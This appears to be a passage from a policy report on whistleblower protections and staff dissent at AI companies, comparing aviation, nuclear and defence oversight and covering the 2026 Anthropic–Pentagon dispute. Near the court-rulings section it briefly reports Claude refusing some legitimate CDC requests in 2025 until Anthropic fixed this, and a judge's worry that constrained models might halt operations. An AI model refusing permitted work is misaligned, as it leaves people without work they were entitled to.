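Dey and colleagues also traced what happened to the people who sued. More than a third said in their lawsuits that the company had fired them, about 16% described harassment and about 10% described threats. Only 21% described no retaliation, which is close to what Dyck and colleagues found. Companies opened an internal investigation into the original complaint in only 6% of cases.

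Their careers recovered better than the earlier study suggests. Among 89 whistleblowers with profiles on a professional networking site, the average person found a new job within about a year, and 52% moved to an equal or better one. Whistleblowers' annual income was about $5,500 to $6,500 (7.3% to 8.6%) lower than that of similar colleagues who had not sued, even ten years later. The average expected reward of about $140,000 would cover more than 20 years of that loss.

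The income figures are rough because Dey and colleagues used the median income of each person's neighbourhood, which misses pay cuts among people who stayed in the same house. The people with networking profiles may also have been more successful than those without. The $140,000 figure is an average across a few large awards and many suits that paid nothing.

An AI engineer would need far more compensation. For someone earning $557,000 a year, the median that Ganz and Koch cite for Anthropic, an 8.6% loss is about $48,000 a year. A $140,000 reward would cover about three years of that loss, or 7% of $2 million in unvested shares. But most people in the study had no rare skills, and a sought-after researcher may find another job much faster if the few companies able to offer one are willing to hire a whistleblower.

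### Making dismissal less costly

Governments can also encourage reporting by reducing the financial harm of losing a job. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) found that when US unemployment benefits rose sharply, employees filed more workplace safety complaints with the regulator. Inspectors also found more violations and imposed more penalties, so the additional complaints had substance. The effect was concentrated in companies where retaliation was more likely, such as those with poor employee relations, which suggests that fear of dismissal had kept people quiet there.

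A seminar abstract that seems to describe an earlier draft of the study, *The effects of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing*, estimated that a law preventing every retaliatory dismissal would raise complaints by 36.9%. No law could prevent them all, and the estimate extrapolates from a partial change in unemployment benefits to the complete removal of a risk. The benefits would hardly help an AI engineer, since California pays at most $450 a week for 26 weeks, or $11,700, about 2% of the engineer's annual pay. A legal defence fund or a rule that shares keep vesting during a dispute would be a closer equivalent to what benefits provide other workers.

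Employees may also keep quiet because they have never heard of a regulator's whistleblower programme or doubt that the regulator will look into their tip, as Heese and Leonelli (2025) note in *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*. Regulators such as the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces US workplace safety rules, therefore publicise their enforcement in press releases, some of which describe the whistleblowers' role. California's Attorney General could do the same at almost no cost, once there is a case to announce. But there are so few frontier AI companies that even a vague announcement might identify the source.

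### How often retaliation claims succeed

OSHA also handles retaliation complaints under more than 20 federal laws, including Sarbanes-Oxley. Moberly (2007), in *Unfulfilled Expectations*, found that employees rarely won Sarbanes-Oxley cases, although scholars and campaigners had praised the act's protections as among the strongest in the world. In the act's first three years, OSHA resolved 361 cases and found for the employee in 13, or 3.6%. Employees who appealed to the Labor Department's administrative judges won six of 93 cases, or 6.5%.

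Most of the losing cases failed before anyone decided whether the company had retaliated. About two-thirds of the employees who lost at OSHA, and 95% of those who lost before a judge, had missed a deadline or had a claim the act didn't cover. For example, judges ruled that the act didn't protect people who worked for a listed company's private subsidiaries or contractors, or who had reported fraud in general rather than fraud on shareholders. When judges did decide whether there had been retaliation, employees won 55.6% of the time.

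Of the whistleblowers who lost at OSHA, 18% lost only because they missed the filing deadline, as did a third of those who lost before a judge. The deadline was 90 days at the time, and Congress later doubled it. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act has the same 90-day limit, so many claimants could lose for a reason unrelated to whether they were right.

Later results were no better. By May 2011 OSHA had upheld 21 Sarbanes-Oxley complaints and dismissed 1,211, according to the Center for Public Integrity (2011). The table totals OSHA's figures for fiscal years 2018 to 2023 under Sarbanes-Oxley and the equivalent laws for aviation and nuclear power.

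| Law | Outcomes | Upheld | Settled | Dismissed | Withdrawn or moved to court |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley | 803 | 9 (1%) | 156 (19%) | 466 (58%) | 172 (21%) |
| Aviation | 484 | 13 (3%) | 81 (17%) | 330 (68%) | 60 (12%) |
| Nuclear power | 159 | 2 (1%) | 43 (27%) | 91 (57%) | 23 (14%) |

OSHA upheld about 2% of the Sarbanes-Oxley complaints that it either upheld or dismissed, much the same as in the years up to 2011. That figure makes the law look weaker than it is, because companies tend to settle the strongest claims. When settlements are counted, about one claimant in five got something, and in nuclear power more than one in four did. The figures don't show how much they got, or how many of the dismissed claims deserved to succeed. In the earlier decision model, the law restored the engineer's whole loss in one case out of four, which now looks like a generous assumption.

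Sarbanes-Oxley may not have encouraged reporting either. Dyck and colleagues found that the share of frauds exposed by employees fell from 18% to 13% after the act. This is weak evidence, because auditors' share rose from 6% to 24%, which would have reduced everyone else's share even if employees had reported just as many frauds.

Legal protection can work even if few people win a claim, because an employer who fears a lawsuit may not fire anyone. Over several decades, many state courts ruled that employers could not dismiss workers for whistleblowing or for claiming compensation for an injury. *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety* (Johnson, Schwab and Koval, 2024) compares states that adopted this rule at different times and concludes that it explained 14% of the fall in fatal injury rates between 1979 and 1994. LawAI considers this same public policy rule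 too unpredictable for AI staff to rely on. The rule may also deter an AI company less, because an engineer who reports a missing test has a less clear case than a factory worker who reports a missing machine guard.

Whistleblowers' rewards and protections also depend on which agency is responsible. GAO's *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (2026), a review by Congress's auditors, shows that the SEC pays for information and investigates retaliation but does not compensate its victims. OSHA can order reinstatement and back pay but offers no rewards. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, promises only confidentiality. OSHA's role may shrink under a fiscal 2027 budget proposal, described by JD Supra, that would leave it handling only complaints under the general workplace safety law, with about 67% of its whistleblower staff. The office that took over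 the other whistleblower statutes would have to learn them while Congress considers adding one for AI.

### Testing company hotlines

Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed US companies. An earlier version of the study, described in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), found that companies whose staff used the internal reporting system one standard deviation more had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and paid 20.4% less in settlements.

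Companies with more reports therefore did not have more trouble. Stubben and Welch think the reports let managers deal with problems early, but it may instead be that well-run companies both encourage reports and give people fewer reasons to sue. The study shows only an association, so it cannot separate the two explanations. Either way, AI companies have a reason not to fear publishing a high number of concerns.

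For *Paper Versus Practice* (2020), Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School tested the hotlines of nearly 250 companies by sending four inquiries asking what to do about bribery, manipulated accounts, harassment and discrimination. One company in five had a fault that hindered reporting, such as a disconnected telephone line, a bounced email or a link to the wrong website. About 10% did not respond in time. In the earlier version of the study, 13% explicitly discouraged anonymous reports, and companies with more recent regulatory violations were more likely to do so.

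A prompt reply doesn't mean anyone investigates. Soltes quotes a manager at the security company ADT, where staff had called the hotline more than seven times over two years about the same theft. Nobody followed up, and a loss that might have been $7,000 grew to more than $100,000.

The same test would work for the anonymous channels that SB 53 requires, and would reveal more than the Future of Life Institute's policy scores. A company that opens its channel only to staff would have to run the test itself or give an outsider an employee account. To be realistic, the test report would also need to describe a plausible fault in a model, because a hotline operator who handles harassment reports well may not know where to send one about a biological safety test.

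### Boeing staff who certified for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to approve every new airliner, but it lacks the staff to check every part, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to approve designs and test results on its behalf. At Boeing, more than 1,000 people have held this role. Boeing pays them and decides whether to promote them. Under an arrangement that began in 2009, Boeing also selected them, and they reported to Boeing managers instead of directly to the FAA.

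Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down. A House of Representatives committee that investigated the crashes reported in 2020 that, years earlier, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake in a simulator, and had judged the result catastrophic. Several Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no sign that they had told the agency.

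The committee also published the results of a 2016 Boeing survey of these employees. Of those who responded, 39% had perceived potential "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Boeing's managers had this warning roughly two years before the first crash. The FAA surveyed 32 employees in 2021, and about a third described pressure or obstacles to being open with the agency. The FAA's sample is too small, and the two surveys too different, to show whether the pressure had eased.

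Congress changed the arrangement in December 2020. The FAA must now approve each employee who acts on its behalf and assign FAA advisers whom those employees can contact directly. A company faces fines if its managers interfere with these employees' work. The law also explicitly extended aviation's ban on retaliation to the staff of aircraft manufacturers and their suppliers.

These reforms helped only partly. An expert panel ordered by Congress reported in February 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation had left fewer opportunities to interfere with the authorised employees, but retaliation was still possible through decisions on their pay and on layoffs. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for a series of violations. In one, an employee had pressed a colleague with certification powers to approve a 737 MAX that the colleague had found did not meet the standards. The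 employee wanted Boeing to deliver the plane on schedule. The FAA treated the pressure as an offence in itself, but the proposed fine was trivial for a company with annual revenue of more than $60 billion.

A panel blew off a Boeing 737 MAX in flight in January 2024. Boeing said its internal "Speak Up" reporting system received over 500% more submissions in the first two months of that year than in the same period of 2023. Conditions in its factories are unlikely to have worsened that much in a few weeks. Employees who had already noticed defects probably became more willing to report them because they now believed managers would listen, or felt less afraid.

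AI companies' safety testers are in a similar position to these employees when they evaluate a model that a government will rely on. They know more about the product than officials do, and they work for a company with a release date to meet. But no regulator appoints them, they have no adviser at a regulator to call, and no rule makes it an offence for a manager to pressure them. They also lack detailed technical standards like those a Boeing inspector can cite when rejecting a part, so a tester who complains of pressure may find it hard to show that the dispute is about more than methods. If governments begin to accept companies' own tests as proof of safety, the Boeing record suggests that governments should approve the testers from the start and protect the testers' pay from the managers whose product they assess.

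Aviation has another system with no counterpart at AI companies. Since 1976 NASA, which does not regulate airlines, has collected confidential safety reports from pilots, controllers and others, and removed their names before sharing the lessons. The programme has received more than two million reports. Someone who breaks a rule by accident can usually avoid an FAA penalty by reporting it within ten days. This gives people a reason to report their own mistakes, which ordinary whistleblower laws do not. An AI version could cover lapses such as an engineer accidentally leaving a test model connected to the internet. Removing names would protect people less than in aviation, however, because all the reports would come from a handful of companies and colleagues might recognise the incident.

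### Nuclear power

A nuclear company employee who faces retaliation can complain to OSHA and seek reinstatement, back pay and damages. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, can separately treat the retaliation as a breach of its safety rules and fine the company or bar the manager from the industry. The law also protects employees who refuse to do something illegal and have told their employer why. NRC rules forbid contracts that stop staff from talking to the agency.

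The NRC also makes itself easy to approach. It stations its own inspectors at every nuclear power plant, where they have offices and can walk around unescorted. It moves them after a few years so that they don't grow too close to the plant's operator. These inspectors resemble the evaluators with "employee-like access" that Sam Altman endorsed, except that the operator cannot withdraw their access and does not pay them directly.

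Even so, the system failed badly at the Millstone plant in Connecticut. In the early 1990s the engineer George Galatis complained that the plant was moving hot fuel into its storage pool in a way its licence did not allow. His managers resisted for many months, and the NRC had known of the practice for years without stopping it. After the story appeared on the cover of TIME in 1996, the NRC ordered the owner, Northeast Utilities, to hire independent overseers to check how it treated employees who raised concerns. Two of the plant's three reactors stayed shut for years before the NRC let them reopen, and the third never restarted.

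The Millstone order made the company's treatment of all its staff a condition of running the plant, which went further than any remedy for a single employee. No government has yet attached such a condition to an AI model. SB 53 lets a court protect someone who has suffered retaliation, but it doesn't let any official keep a model off the market until staff feel able to speak. That threat might be weaker against an AI company anyway, because it could keep selling its older models, whereas a reactor can't move abroad and earns nothing while shut.

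The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a procedure for "differing professional opinions" among its own experts. An employee who thinks the agency has taken the wrong position on safety submits the argument in writing. A panel that did not make the original decision examines the technical merits and writes a report. The panel normally includes someone from a list the employee proposes. A senior manager then rules on the dispute and must explain the ruling. The employee can appeal to the top of the agency and can ask the NRC to publish the file.

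In 2013 Michael Peck, formerly the NRC's senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, used the procedure to argue that the reactors should shut down until the owner proved they could withstand an earthquake on newly discovered faults. The NRC rejected his argument in 2014, but he got a reasoned answer from people other than those he had criticised, and outsiders could read both sides. In 2018, some other employees who had raised differing views said in an internal NRC study that they believed their careers had suffered for it.

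OpenAI's review of safety concerns, by comparison, mainly checks whether the right people made the decision with enough information, while a panel on the NRC model would judge whether the decision itself was right. An AI company could set up such a panel without any new law, but the panel would have to work much faster than the NRC, which takes months over a review. It would also have less information to work with, since nuclear engineers share decades of operating data and accepted methods for estimating the risk of an accident.

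### Defence contractors

Employees of defence contractors who suffer retaliation can complain to the Pentagon's inspector general. The office's half-yearly reports to Congress typically show dozens of contractor reprisal complaints closed and at most a handful upheld, sometimes none. The office dismisses most complaints early, without a full investigation. As with OSHA, the totals cannot show whether employees brought weak cases or investigators set too high a standard. Either way, an AI engineer on a Pentagon contract should not count on this route to get a job back, and should plan for the lawsuit that the statute allows if the agency fails to act.

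The government's interest as a customer can work against the employee. In 2010 Walter Tamosaitis was a senior engineer at the Hanford site in Washington state, where contractors were building a plant to treat waste from nuclear weapons production. The contractors were trying to meet a deadline tied to their fee when he warned that tanks might not mix the waste safely. Within days he lost his post on the project. An independent federal safety board later criticised the project's safety culture, and the Energy Department halted work on parts of the plant over technical problems, including mixing. Tamosaitis settled with his employer for $4.1 million in 2015.

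Congress's auditors found in 2016 that the Energy Department had penalised contractors for retaliation only twice in 20 years. The department wanted the plant finished and had few other companies it could hire. A government that depends on two or three AI companies would be in much the same position.

Employees have had more success helping the government recover money. Sarah Feinberg, an employee of the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton, told managers that the company was charging the government for losses in its commercial and foreign business. She resigned and filed a qui tam suit in 2016. Booz Allen paid $377 million to settle it in 2023, without admitting liability, and Feinberg received about $70 million. It helped that investigators could check her claim against the company's accounts.

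Safety tests can be harder to check, even when they are simple. For more than 30 years Elaine Thomas, a metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma, falsified strength tests on steel for US Navy submarines. She told investigators she changed some results because she thought it was "stupid" of the Navy to require a test at -100°F. A colleague in the laboratory noticed altered records in 2017 and reported them. Contractors must disclose credible evidence of certain crimes, and the foundry's owner, Bradken, told the Navy about the discrepancies. It at first suggested that they were not fraud, but later paid $10.9 million.

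An AI engineer may sincerely believe, as Thomas did, that a required test is pointless. Thomas's colleague could prove the falsification because the original measurements still existed and the contract specified what the steel had to withstand. An AI company's test logs could serve the same purpose if staff cannot alter them and the contract specifies which tests the model must pass. The duty to disclose would help less. It comes from the rules for ordinary procurement contracts, which do not automatically apply to "other transaction" agreements such as OpenAI's.

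## Cases of staff opposing military and government work

Unlike the engineers at Boeing and Hanford, who warned that a product might fail, staff at Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have mostly objected to how a government wanted to use a product that worked. Whistleblower law rarely covers such objections, so these employees have relied on letters, sit-ins, resignations and, in 2026, a court brief.

### Project Maven

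In early 2018, it became widely known inside Google that the company was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. By early April, more than 3,000 employees had signed a letter asking chief executive Sundar Pichai to cancel the contract and promise never to build "warfare technology". The letter later passed 4,000 signatures, nearly 5% of Google's workforce of about 85,000. About a dozen employees resigned.

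On 1 June 2018 Diane Greene, then head of Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired the next year. Google then published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that breaks international norms. In October it dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it couldn't be sure the work would fit those principles.

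The protest led Google to give up its drone work for the Pentagon. However, Amazon and Microsoft took over the work, according to *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026). The protest's effect on Google faded. In December 2022, Google won a share of another Pentagon cloud contract, worth up to $9 billion, and in February 2025 it removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance from its public principles.

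### Project Nimbus

In 2021 Google and Amazon won a $1.2 billion contract, known as Project Nimbus, to supply cloud computing to the Israeli government. Some of their staff objected that Israel could use the technology against Palestinians. On 16 April 2024 Google employees held sit-ins at offices in New York and in Sunnyvale, California, where they occupied the office of the head of Google Cloud. Police arrested nine people. Google fired 28 employees the next day and more within a week. The organisers counted about 50 firings in total.

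Google kept the contract, which it said was not for sensitive military work involving weapons or intelligence. It also said that the protesters had stopped colleagues from working. Some of the fired employees said they had not disrupted anything, and filed a complaint with the federal labour board.

Israeli officials said in 2021 that the contract barred the companies from cutting off services because of a boycott. The form of protest made dismissal easier to defend, because occupying an executive's office breaks ordinary workplace rules in a way that signing a letter usually doesn't. US labour law protects workers who act together over pay and conditions, but it's much less clear that it protects protests over a company's choice of customers.

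### Microsoft and the Israeli military

Microsoft employees ran a similar campaign against the Israeli military's use of Azure, the company's cloud service. In April 2025 two of them interrupted Microsoft's 50th-anniversary celebrations and lost their jobs. Microsoft said in May that internal and outside reviews had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. It admitted it couldn't see what customers did with its software on their own servers.

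In August the Guardian and two partner outlets reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military surveillance agency, was storing huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. Their evidence included leaked Microsoft documents. Microsoft commissioned another outside review. Later that month protesters camped at its headquarters, and seven people occupied the office of its president, Brad Smith, who said only two of them were current employees. Microsoft fired at least four employees over the August protests.

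On 25 September Smith told staff that the review had confirmed parts of the Guardian's story. He credited the newspaper's reporting, not the protesters. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians, so it had cut off some storage and AI services to a unit of the Israeli defence ministry. Microsoft kept its other Israeli contracts.

The leak may well have achieved more than the sit-in at Smith's office. The protests had gone on for months without changing the contract, while Microsoft acted within seven weeks of the Guardian's report. But the campaign probably made that report harder to ignore, and Microsoft had an obvious motive for not crediting people it had just fired.

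### The Pentagon's demands on Anthropic

In the 2026 dispute, Anthropic itself opposed the government. The Pentagon had used the company's AI model, Claude, since 2024 under terms that forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing laws were not written to cover.

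On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the limits. If it refused, he would either use emergency powers to compel it or designate it a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage or spy on military systems. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth told military contractors to end all business with the company.

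The dispute shows how a government can use employees' words against a company, though it reveals little about dissent at Anthropic, where staff could side with their executives. In his memo justifying the designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael complained that Anthropic's leadership had questioned the use of its technology in active operations. Michael later explained that an unnamed Anthropic executive had made a comment to a software supplier. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to its technology being used in active operations.

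In court, the government also cited a leaked memo in which Amodei had criticised the Pentagon to his staff. A company that has been through this has good reason to discourage employees from asking contractors about military uses, and its executives have reason to tell staff less about their disputes with officials.

### Letters and a court brief

Employees of Anthropic's rivals Google and OpenAI quickly took its side in a joint letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", which kept gaining signatures into March. About half of the early signers counted in Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* had signed by name. Nolan put the total at nearly 900 by 10 March, and TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* put it at nearly a thousand. Threshold models predict such growth, although some people may simply have heard about the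 letter late.

More than 100 AI employees at Google also wrote to its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, asking the company to adopt the same two limits, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines*. Workers at Amazon and Microsoft joined other letters, as HCAMag's *Tech sector rallies against Pentagon demands for AI weapons use* reported.

On 9 March Anthropic challenged the designation in courts in San Francisco and Washington. Within hours more than 30 OpenAI and Google employees, including Dean, filed a brief supporting the company. They signed in a personal capacity and warned that punishing Anthropic would damage American competitiveness in AI. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a similar brief, filed in the Washington case four days later.

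Unlike most open letters, a legal brief reaches someone with the power to decide. In her August ruling for Anthropic, Judge Rita Lin twice cited a brief from 38 AI employees as evidence that the government's actions were discouraging professional debate about AI risks. The signers were giving their opinion of the effect and had presumably not been silenced themselves. But the legal test was whether the punishment would deter "a person of ordinary firmness", and the government did not dispute that it would.

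Lin's ruling rests on the First Amendment, which bars the government from punishing people and companies for their speech. The ruling would not help an employee whom OpenAI fired for criticising a Pentagon contract, because the First Amendment does not bind private employers.

### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified work with the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, on 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three prohibited uses: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. But the contract allows "all lawful purposes", and it bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control.

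The company says the limits are stronger than their wording suggests because it runs the models in the cloud instead of on devices such as drones, controls the safety filters, and assigns its own security-cleared staff to the work. Critics were not persuaded, and Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called the claim about surveillance "misleading at best".

The deal caused dissent among OpenAI's staff and a customer boycott of ChatGPT. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics, resigned, saying that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation deserved "more deliberation than they got". Altman apologised for a deal he called "sloppy and opportunistic".

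On 2 March OpenAI and the Pentagon added a ban on intentional surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from commercial brokers. The Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a separate agreement. These were real concessions, made within three days, but it's impossible to tell how much the staff contributed, since customers and outside lawyers were complaining about the same clauses.

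The agreement also creates a small group of cleared engineers and safety researchers at OpenAI who may notice if the Pentagon crosses one of the limits, but secrecy law would let them tell very few people.

### The court rulings

On 27 August Judge Lin, in San Francisco, ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The evidence undermined the claim that the company was a threat. Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it, or see what the Pentagon asked it to do. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael had told Amodei in an email about a possible contract, "I think we are very close here." Lin struck down the designation, the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

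On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority found the designation reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that "overly constrained" models might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail.

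Katsas's worry has some basis. Even if Anthropic can't access a deployed model, the model's training may lead it to refuse a request. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic helped fix the problem. But the Pentagon used a version built for national security work and could test it before deployment. The two limits in dispute were contract terms that the company had no technical means of enforcing.

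On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the upheld designation keeps Anthropic out of military contracts, and the company says its dispute with the Pentagon has cost it billions of dollars in business.

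### Google's classified agreement

Google agreed in late April 2026 to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose", despite the staff letter to Pichai. About 1,000 people had signed the letter by early May, according to a Google DeepMind researcher cited in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026). Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military. On 1 May, the Pentagon named Google among eight companies with agreements on classified networks (*Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny*, EconoTimes, 2026).

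The agreement states that Gemini "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but experts told Nolan that this wording does not bind the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock of LawAI interpreted the contract as also requiring Google to remove technical safeguards that block lawful uses. Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind scientist who had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, publicly called it "shameful".

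The anonymous researcher said many colleagues had not heard of the deal, or even of the letter, because management had never clearly announced the contract. The researcher hoped staff could at least win more transparency. Without it, employees would have little to report even if the Pentagon misused Gemini, because they can't see what happens on a classified network.

Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind, resigned over its military contracts, according to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026). The BBC spoke to several others who had recently resigned or were leaving, in a report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026). Google has not announced any change to the agreement.

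### Union organising at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind staff in London are seeking union recognition as a more lasting form of pressure. On 12 November 2026, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the UK body that handles disputes over recognition. They want it to confirm that they have enough support for a ballot, whose result would bind the company. *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which relays a WIRED report, puts the number of eligible staff at about 1,000, while *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) gives 1,200.

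Concern about the Israeli military's use of Google's technology prompted much of the campaign. Two organisers told Steinhorn that they want a collective agreement to include the right to refuse work, particularly on technology that automates killing or surveillance.

The two sides disagree about the talks before the application. A CWU official told WIRED that management had refused to negotiate seriously and passed the matter to human resources. Google DeepMind replied that it had acted in good faith and listened both to employees who wanted a union and to those who opposed one. *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) reports that Google has also agreed to let another union, Prospect, recruit in its UK offices. The agreement is weak evidence of Google's attitude to unions, because a new law gives them a right of access to workplaces.

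Winning the ballot would not by itself give staff a right to refuse work. When a union gains recognition through the committee, UK law requires the employer to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays, unless both sides agree to cover more. A strike over a military contract might also lack legal protection, which covers employment disputes but not political protests. But a recognised union could give up other demands in exchange for a right to refuse, and it would still exist after anger over one contract had faded.

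### Support for military work

Many AI staff do not share these objections. In 2020, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology published a survey of 160 AI professionals in the United States. Only about a quarter viewed Pentagon-funded AI work negatively, and the rest were positive or neutral. Respondents were more willing to work on humanitarian projects than on combat projects. The survey is small and predates today's frontier companies, but nothing similar covers their current staff.

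When Meta executive Andrew Bosworth joined the Army Reserve in 2025, he said that Silicon Valley had long kept its patriotism hidden. OpenAI argues that the US military "absolutely needs strong AI models" because potential adversaries are adopting them. An employee who believes this may think that colleagues who refuse military work are leaving soldiers with worse tools.

Officials instead focus on who has the right to decide. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations and said such decisions belonged to the president and the American people, "not unelected tech executives". The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, objected to Lin's ruling on similar grounds. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that a supplier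 of vital AI creates uncertainty by keeping control over lawful military uses.

This argument is strongest when the military already depends on a product. Michael told the court that Anthropic's leaders had proposed in December 2025 that the Pentagon call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits. If that is accurate, an operation could have depended on someone at Anthropic answering that call. But Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

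The argument is weaker where elected representatives have not decided the issue. Legal experts told Nolan that the government may lawfully buy Americans' personal data from brokers and analyse it with AI, which can amount in practice to mass surveillance. Congress passed the main surveillance laws without current AI systems in mind. Staff who oppose "any lawful use" can therefore argue that they are not overruling legislators, because they are asking for a limit until legislators consider the question.

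### Why some protests succeeded

The table compares the five cases in which staff opposed their own employer's contract.

| Case | Staff action | Company's response | Government's response | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Project Maven, 2018 | Over 4,000 signatures and about a dozen resignations | Let the contract expire | Used other suppliers | Google left military AI work for some years |
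| Google, Project Nimbus, 2024 | Sit-ins, with nine arrests | Fired at least 28 people | Kept the contract | Nothing known in the contract |
| Microsoft, Israeli military, 2025 | Disrupted events, a camp and a sit-in | Fired protesters, then cut off some services | Reportedly moved the data elsewhere | One unit lost some services |
| OpenAI, Pentagon, 2026 | Internal dissent and at least one resignation | Renegotiated some terms | Accepted new wording | Tighter limits on surveillance |
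| Google, Pentagon, 2026 | About 1,000 signatures and several resignations | Signed and defended the deal | Made similar deals with other companies | Nothing known in the contract |

Staff bargaining power explains the contrast between Google's two Pentagon contracts fairly well. The 1,000 employees who signed in 2026 were about 0.5% of a workforce that had grown to roughly 190,000, a tenth of the share who signed over Maven. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs had weakened employees and that Google had made organising harder by closing internal mailing lists and its internal social network.

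Google's staff can still organise on a large scale. In July 2026 union leaders delivered a petition with 4,500 signatures for protection from layoffs, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *4,500 Google employees sign petition demanding layoff protections* (2026). More people may care about losing their jobs than about military contracts, or they may think it safer to speak up about layoffs. A few AI researchers have far more individual bargaining power than anyone had in 2018, but they don't seem to have used it collectively.

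Microsoft partially withdrew after protests by a small group it could easily dismiss, so bargaining power doesn't explain that case. Management's own position fits better, because Microsoft's terms already banned mass surveillance. Executives could act on the leaked evidence by enforcing that rule, without conceding that the protesters were right about anything else.

Management's position has to be judged by what the company had committed to before the protest, because judging it by the outcome would be circular. In 2018 Google had no settled policy on military AI, so a large protest could influence one. By 2024 it had defended Nimbus for three years, and by 2026 it had dropped its pledge on weapons. OpenAI had announced that it shared Anthropic's limits, so critics could demand a contract that matched the announcement. On this measure, staff won concessions where management was undecided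 or had already made a relevant promise, but not where it had publicly committed to the work.

Government pressure seems to make refusing harder without determining what companies decide. In 2026, every company could see what had happened to Anthropic, and Google could argue that refusing the Pentagon's terms carried serious legal and business risks. But Google had removed its weapons pledge a year before the designation, and it kept the Nimbus contract without any known threat from Washington. Anthropic faced the most pressure and did not give in. Pressure probably matters most to executives who were inclined to sign anyway.

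Management's position is the best of the three explanations, but five cases are too few to establish it, and three of them involve one company. The explanations also overlap, since staff helped create Google's 2018 principles, which then shaped management's position for years. If the pattern holds, employees who want to change a contract should first look for a promise it breaks and evidence of the breach. Companies that value their freedom to sell should also then expect staff to cite the companies' own principles when they object.

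### Refusals that leave no record

All five cases are known because people protested in public or spoke to journalists. Someone who quietly asks for other work, or turns down a job offer because of a military contract, leaves no public record. In 2018 nine Google engineers refused to build a security feature that the company needed for sensitive government contracts, and managers postponed it. The public learned of this only because Bloomberg reported it months later. Because their skills were scarce, the nine engineers may have had as much effect on that project as a petition signed by thousands.

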